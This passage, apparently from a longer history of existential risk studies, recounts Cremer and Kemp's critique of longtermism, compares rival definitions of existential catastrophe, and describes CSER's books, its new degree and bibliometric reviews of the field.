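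Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Cremer was describing private conversations with unnamed people and the funders were making promises about the future. But researchers can censor themselves even if no funder would punish them. Cremer reported that many effective altruists had privately thanked the pair for writing something they would not have dared to write themselves, which suggests that the fear was real, whether or not it was justified.

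### Separating the questions and asking the public

Cremer and Kemp proposed that researchers separate four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different kinds of society, the causes of global catastrophes, and the causes of extinction. A virologist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without deciding how good the future would otherwise have been. They also wanted the field to borrow newer methods of risk assessment from climate science, such as accounting for "response risk", the danger that an attempt to reduce a risk does harm of its own.

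Above all, they wanted democracy, with assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberating on proposed policies and the field itself recruiting people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. They cited work by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse one whose members are individually better. They also cited evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war. None of this research directly tests whether a citizens' assembly can judge a risk such as that from a new virus experiment, but it gives some reason to try.

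In the forum post, Cremer went further and called for effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and make its funding decisions transparent. Cremer also wrote that the pair did not hate longtermism, utilitarianism or transhumanism, and that they agreed with some facets of each.

### Three test cases

It is worth checking whether the rival definitions make any practical difference. Imagine three futures:

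- Humanity lives in comfort forever but never makes another major technological advance.
- Civilisation collapses and later recovers completely.
- A dictator takes over the world, but the regime eventually falls.

| Future | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | TERRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable stagnation | Existential | Depends on what one values | Not existential |
| Collapse, then recovery | Not existential | Existential if recovery looked unlikely | Existential |
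| Dictatorship that falls | Not existential | Existential if it looked likely to last | Not existential |

Bostrom counts stagnation as existential because humanity never realises its potential. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, someone who hoped for trillions of posthumans has lost nearly everything, while someone who only wanted contented people on Earth has lost nothing. Stagnation is not existential under TERRA's definition, because humanity has not died out and civilisation has not collapsed.

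Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote their definition for cases like the dictatorship. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and permanent dictatorship is worth nothing. Humanity starts with a 90% chance of a free future, so the expected value is 90. Then a dictator takes over who has a 90% chance of ruling forever, and the expected value falls to 10. The takeover destroys eight-ninths of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if the regime falls a century later. The regime's fall would be an "existential hope", their term for an event that causes a large gain in expected value. If everyone could see from the start that the regime would soon collapse, little expected value would be lost. The same reasoning applies to a collapse of civilisation.

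For Bostrom, neither the dictatorship nor the collapse is existential, because neither does permanent damage. TERRA's definition does not require permanence, so a collapse counts even if people later rebuild. A dictatorship might kill enough people to be a global catastrophe under TERRA, but it would not be existential. (Oddly, TERRA lists permanent totalitarian rule among its types of risk, though a regime could last forever without extinction or collapse.)

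All three definitions include extinction, but they differ on each of these futures, so two people who estimate "existential risk" may be estimating different things. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. As Cremer and Kemp note, journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although Ord's figure also covers collapses without recovery and permanent dystopias.

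Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but leaves open what that potential is. Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then work out what it wants during a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify every threat to our potential without some idea of what it is. They concede that an asteroid strike would close off many good futures on almost any view. Their objection is stronger for stagnation, where people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

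### Seven questions and a statement

The next contributors tried to keep the two sides in one field. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) asked how scholars should choose which risks to study, why these deserve priority over other global problems, and what approaches are available. They also asked how the field could be a coherent science, how it should pursue influence, how diverse it is, and how it should discuss such matters as it grows. They explored why people might answer these questions differently, but gave no definitive answers. The question about science is close to one raised at Price's Arizona workshop in CSER's early years.

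In May 2023 CSER and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute held a joint workshop on pluralism. Seventeen other participants then signed Futerman's *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). They included Beard and Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at Bostrom's institute, so not all the signatories came from the critics' side.

The statement mainly argues that the evidence is too sparse to show that any one approach is right, so the field should pursue several as a hedge. It adds that disagreement can produce ideas nobody would have had alone, that broad coalitions help in politics, and that nobody can be certain about ethics. The signatories wanted more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology and archaeology, and wanted the community as a whole, rather than a few funders, to decide which approaches get support. They admitted that this would take time and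 money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were not very impressed. One, posting as quinn, wanted a list of which neglected views deserved another look and which should stay neglected. Another, Larks, said the movement was overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it might attract conservatives. Futerman explained that the statement had to be vague for people with such different views to sign it, and suggested developing an approach to existential risk based on the ideas of the conservative thinker Edmund Burke.

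John Halstead, who has written about climate change and existential risk, also objected that the statement was vague. If differences are a strength, Halstead asked, why not recruit homophobes and supporters of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan? Futerman agreed that the community needed some limit on the differences it accepted, but wanted it to negotiate that limit over time. I find Halstead's objection hard to dismiss, because the statement gives a funder with one grant and ten unusual proposals little help in choosing between them.

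In the discussion of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, Halstead also argued that there would be less variety in the world as a whole if effective altruism became more like other movements trying to do good. Halstead estimated that it makes up less than 1% of them. Futerman replied that the signatories wanted to build a wider academic field that included effective altruists, not to remake effective altruism. The two positions are compatible as long as the field has sources of money outside effective altruism.

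Another reader, Oscar Delaney, argued that the more qualities an employer or funder selects for, the less strongly it can select for each one. Futerman doubted that the existing criteria identified the most valuable work, and suggested a lottery among all proposals above a certain standard.

Pluralism was not CSER's official line. One commenter familiar with the centre's internal discussions wrote that much of CSER was indifferent to, or disagreed with, the activist outlook that outsiders associated with the centre. Outside CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute issued its own statement in favour of a pluralistic field.

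### Where the sides part

Both sides want to prevent extinction, and few on either side object to bringing in more disciplines. The two sides disagree much more about disasters that humanity would survive. Bostrom warned against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" instead of on reducing existential risk. That advice is useful only if researchers can tell in advance which disasters would do permanent damage. Cremer and Kemp doubt that they can, given that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. Ord takes a middle position, arguing that some lesser catastrophes deserve attention because they make an existential one more likely.

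They also disagree about whether to stop dangerous technologies. Bostrom expects people to eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless technological progress as a whole effectively stops. Bostrom and Ord therefore favour developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp ask why this would be easier than a ban, and point to the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. Part of this dispute is about facts, and more historical cases would help resolve it. The rest is about values, because Bostrom considers a permanent halt to technological progress an existential catastrophe, while many pluralists might accept one to avoid the dangers.

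The dispute also covered who should decide on risky policies. Cremer and Kemp would put them to citizens, who they think are often more cautious than their governments. One reader of Cremer's post objected that the paper ignored the difficulty of including future generations. Halstead asked what a radical democrat should do if most voters rejected climate science. Futerman admitted to not having resolved the tension between expertise and democracy, and doubted whether anyone can be an expert on events that have never happened.

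## Textbooks, degrees and the evidence that a field exists (2023–2026)

While its researchers argued about ethics, CSER was also preparing to teach. It published an introductory book in 2023 and a collection of research in 2024, both free to download, and planned to launch a master's degree in 2025.

### The two books

*The Era of Global Risk* (Rees, Richards and colleagues, 2023) introduces the subject to students and to anyone who wants to reduce the dangers. The essays are new. Their contributors work at CSER or collaborate with it, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now includes CSER. Some chapters explain how to study and manage global risk. Others cover particular dangers, including environmental breakdown, new technologies, natural disasters and nuclear weapons.

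The second book, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), is for readers who want the research itself. It contains 23 chapters, some new and some reprinted.

| Part | Chapters | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| History, concepts and norms | 5 | The field's history, Cremer and Kemp's critique, ways of classifying risks |
| Methods, tools and approaches | 6 | Estimating probabilities, horizon-scanning, TERRA, a dataset on how long states last |
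| Risk drivers and impacts | 6 | Volcanoes, climate change, bioengineering, AI |
| Policy, institutions and impacts | 6 | Nuclear disarmament, autonomous weapons, future generations, investors |

In their introduction, the editors, Beard and Hobson, compare modern thinking about catastrophe with the story of Noah's flood, in which a single disaster arrives from outside and one forewarned man saves his family and the animals. They think people still fall back on this story when they imagine a hostile AI, or a few survivors sitting out a nuclear winter in a bunker. People often ask them what we should worry about most, as if survival depended on guessing the right disaster. The editors would rather the field studied slow damage that builds up within society, and measures that help against many disasters at once, though they admit that "these are not such good stories".

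The chapter on volcanoes, by Mani, Tzachor and Cole, is a good example of what they want. Earlier researchers had mostly worried about the biggest eruptions. Mani and colleagues instead used the idea of exposure from disaster studies. They compared the positions of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes, and argued that even a fairly small eruption could do worldwide harm if it happened in the wrong place.

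Other chapters are more experimental. Jayanti and Avin simulated an official inquiry into a death caused by an autonomous weapon, and concluded that rules requiring "human control" would probably not be enough. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues that the field needs to explore many unlikely hypotheses, although the incentives in science tend to make researchers cautious.

### How varied the anthology is

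Open Book Publishers describes *An Anthology of Global Risk* as "a diversity of key texts" from researchers "in and around" CSER. The second phrase is accurate, since at least 18 of the 23 chapters have an author who has worked at the centre. Kemp contributed to eight chapters, Beard to six, and at least one of them to 11. The other five chapters are also connected to the centre. Liu and colleagues first presented theirs at a CSER conference, for example, and Richards, another chapter's lead author, co-edited the 2023 book.

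The range of risks is wider. Three chapters are mainly about climate change or attempts to counteract it, and three are about AI or autonomous weapons. Volcanoes, bioengineering and nuclear weapons get one each. No chapter is devoted to asteroids, natural pandemics or the collapse of ecosystems, though some of the general chapters touch on them.

The ethical range is much narrower. The book includes Cremer and Kemp's attack on the techno-utopian approach in full, but nothing in the chapter titles or the editors' summaries suggests a defence of longtermism. The closest is a chapter on how British policymakers could represent future generations, a goal someone can support without thinking that the far future matters most. None of the chapters is by Bostrom, Ord or MacAskill. The editors also say that much of the field is still committed to consequentialism and Bayesian reasoning, and that neither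 is directly related to existential risk.

A student who read only this anthology would meet longtermism, the main rival approach, largely through its critics, even though Beard had signed the statement on pluralism the year before. Editors are free to choose what they like, and longtermists have published plenty of books of their own. The editors say the book signals "the establishment of an entirely new field of study", but it is better evidence that a school of thought has formed at Cambridge.

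### The degrees

In September 2024 CSER advertised for two assistant professors to lead what it called the "world's first full-time postgraduate course in Existential Risk Studies", an MPhil (a master's degree) in Global Risk and Resilience (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, 2024). The course was meant to help define good research practice and "credential new cohorts of researchers and practitioners". Applicants needed a doctorate "in a relevant field", and the posts were fixed-term and funded for four years.

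The first students were due to start on 1 October 2025. University Compare, a course listings website, gives the length of the course as nine months full-time. Students would learn the field's methods, study a global challenge of their choice and take part in a group exercise in imagining possible futures. They would also learn how policy is made on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear weapons. Cambridge wanted to produce well-informed contacts for the field in government and industry as well as researchers.

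That early description promised an understanding of "the emerging transdisciplinary field of ERS". The University of Cambridge's 2026 description refers instead to "the field of global risk studies" and lists existential risk as one of its topics. The university gives no reason for the change. Students may hardly notice, because the degree has kept the same title and the content looks similar. The change matters more to those who want a discipline called existential risk studies, because the course they designed to train its researchers no longer uses the name.

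Cambridge is now also taking applications for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, and the first students will start in October 2027. The university says experts from a wide range of disciplines will supervise them. If they take three or four years, they will finish the first doctorates in the subject in about 2030 or 2031. Until then, everyone who teaches it will have trained in something else, which is normal for a new field.

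At least one teaching post already has the subject in its title. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Charlotte Hammer, Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Health Security), among the staff.

### Influence outside Cambridge

All of this has happened at one university. Cambridge claimed a wider influence for CSER in a case study for the REF, the national exercise that rates research at British universities. It wrote that the centre had helped to "grow and shape the field" by advising new research centres and philanthropic funders. But it described these centres as "non-academic", so this is not a claim that CSER spread the subject to other universities. Cambridge also credited CSER's research and lobbying with getting governments and AI companies to pay more attention to existential risk. CSER may well have contributed,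 but many other people were lobbying for the same thing, and universities have a financial interest in doing well in the REF.

There is better evidence that the vocabulary has spread among governments. Jehn and colleagues note that the Pact for the Future, from a 2024 United Nations summit, explicitly mentions existential risks. In the United States, a law on global catastrophic risk led the research organisation RAND to assess six types of threat, from AI to super-volcanoes. Both could have happened without an academic discipline, however, and Jehn and colleagues add that many countries still leave such risks out of their national risk assessments.

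### Counting the literature

The most thorough evidence on the field is a review by Jehn and colleagues, published in July 2025. They searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437.

They then used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Sharing a rarely cited reference counts for more than sharing a widely cited one. A paper cited by four documents in the collection adds 1/4 to the strength of the link between any two of them, while a paper cited by 400 adds only 1/400. Software used these links to sort the documents into clusters, and the team read titles and abstracts to identify each cluster's topic.

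Many clusters turned out to be irrelevant, because people also write about the "existential risk" to a patient or an industry. The team kept 1,105 documents, a little under a third of the original total, and identified ten clusters:

- the field's founding texts
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism
- global resilience and food security
- risk management
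- reasoning about risk
- emerging biotechnologies

The literature grew by around 23% a year, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These counts still include some irrelevant documents, but Jehn and colleagues saw the same trend in TERRA, where people had checked the papers by hand. Output fell in 2020, possibly because researchers had turned to Covid-19.

It is harder to say whether the ten clusters make up one field. They all share at least some references, and most link back to the founding texts. But Jehn and colleagues think this is probably because researchers cite those texts for their definitions, and they found that other fields often use existential risk only as a talking point. An otherwise ordinary economics paper that quotes Bostrom in its introduction does not belong to a new discipline. The work on food security is stronger evidence of a field, because it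 grew directly out of the founding texts. It includes research on how to feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

Nuclear war itself has no cluster, although people have studied it since 1945. Most of its specialists have their own literature and rarely cite this one. Ecosystem collapse is also largely missing, perhaps for the same reason. AI, by contrast, accounts for about a quarter of the documents each year. The field aims to compare all the great dangers, but it is still most closely connected to those that had few specialists of their own when it began.

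The authors are not very diverse. About 60% of publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom. Around 75% of authors are men, judging by software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of those ten worked at four organisations: CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies food supplies after catastrophes. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, CSER became the only one of the four still inside a university.

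The field as a whole still has no journal. *Futures* comes closest, but it mainly serves the founding-texts cluster, while work on AI tends to go to *AI & Society*. Jehn and colleagues would like a new open-access journal, but concede that the field may be too small for one, or that its researchers may do more good by publishing in other fields' journals. They also recommend the name "global catastrophic risk", because searches for "existential risk" return so much irrelevant material. The anthology, the new course description and the review each use a different name for the field.

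Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is "now firmly established", though still partly cut off from other research communities. Three of the nine authors work at CSER and two, including Jehn, at ALLFED, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study. They know the literature well but have an obvious interest in finding that the field is established. Their data and code are public, so sceptics can check the counts. Whether the field is "established" is more a matter of judgement, and the word may overstate how secure its funding is. A large share of the funding for global catastrophic risk now goes to AI, and in 2025 ALLFED was having to cut many of its programmes.

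### A sample of current work

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, published the same year, is a good example of current work on the pluralist side of the field. Arnscheidt and colleagues start from hazards and vulnerabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, and add two more ideas.

The first is amplification, the process by which a disaster does far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck in the Suez Canal, and the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The second is latent risk, which arises from present conditions but becomes active only in certain future situations, especially after a catastrophe. For example, a country that can't grow enough food without imported fertiliser may have no problem until trade breaks down.

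Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more prone to amplification, partly because it is more connected. The number of air passengers rose from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019, which helps diseases spread. But connections also protect people, since a region with a bad harvest can import food. The team explains how both can be true with a borrowed thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will.

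This recognisably continues earlier work at CSER, and a field needs researchers who build on each other's concepts. But like Liu and colleagues' formula, it comes without numbers, and the team says it is not a complete causal model. A government could use it to look for weak points, but not to work out whether the overall risk is rising or how much a given measure would reduce it.

Even basic definitions still vary. As a rough guide, Arnscheidt and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people. TERRA's threshold is 10 million, so a pandemic that killed 50 million people would be a global catastrophe only by TERRA's definition.

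### Criticism from outside

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, looked at the part of the literature that deals with AI. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 papers on AI and existential risk. After they removed duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject, 81 remained. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

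Bareis and colleagues criticise many papers for defining AI by comparing it with humans, and then moving from existing systems to a future artificial general intelligence without saying clearly what that would be. Some papers treat machine consciousness as only a matter of time. Others give dates and probabilities for events that have never happened. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look objective. Beard, Rowe and Fox made a related complaint in 2020, when they found that researchers kept citing poor estimates.

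The most useful criticism is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on, or the interests of the companies that build it. Most treat AI as something that develops by itself. Bareis and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of social scientists and humanities scholars, and call for more attention to how AI is built and used today.

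Bareis and colleagues' sample is seriously limited because, as Jehn and colleagues point out, much of the technical research on advanced AI appears on online forums and in other places that these databases do not cover. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not cover every view, but they mainly have missing critics in mind. AI has also advanced a great deal since they ran their search, so it is harder now to dismiss very capable systems as speculation. They are also not always careful about who believes what. They place the investor Marc Andreessen in the longtermist movement alongside Bostrom and Ord, although he has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

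The review also cites CSER's own work, listing *Artificial Canaries*, by Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, which Beard and Hobson reprinted in their anthology, among the papers that rely on an expert survey about human-level AI. Yet Bareis and colleagues, like the pluralists at Cambridge, distrust longtermism and want to study technology together with the economic and political systems around it. Arnscheidt and colleagues, for instance, discuss why companies and governments find it profitable or rational to create dangerous technologies.
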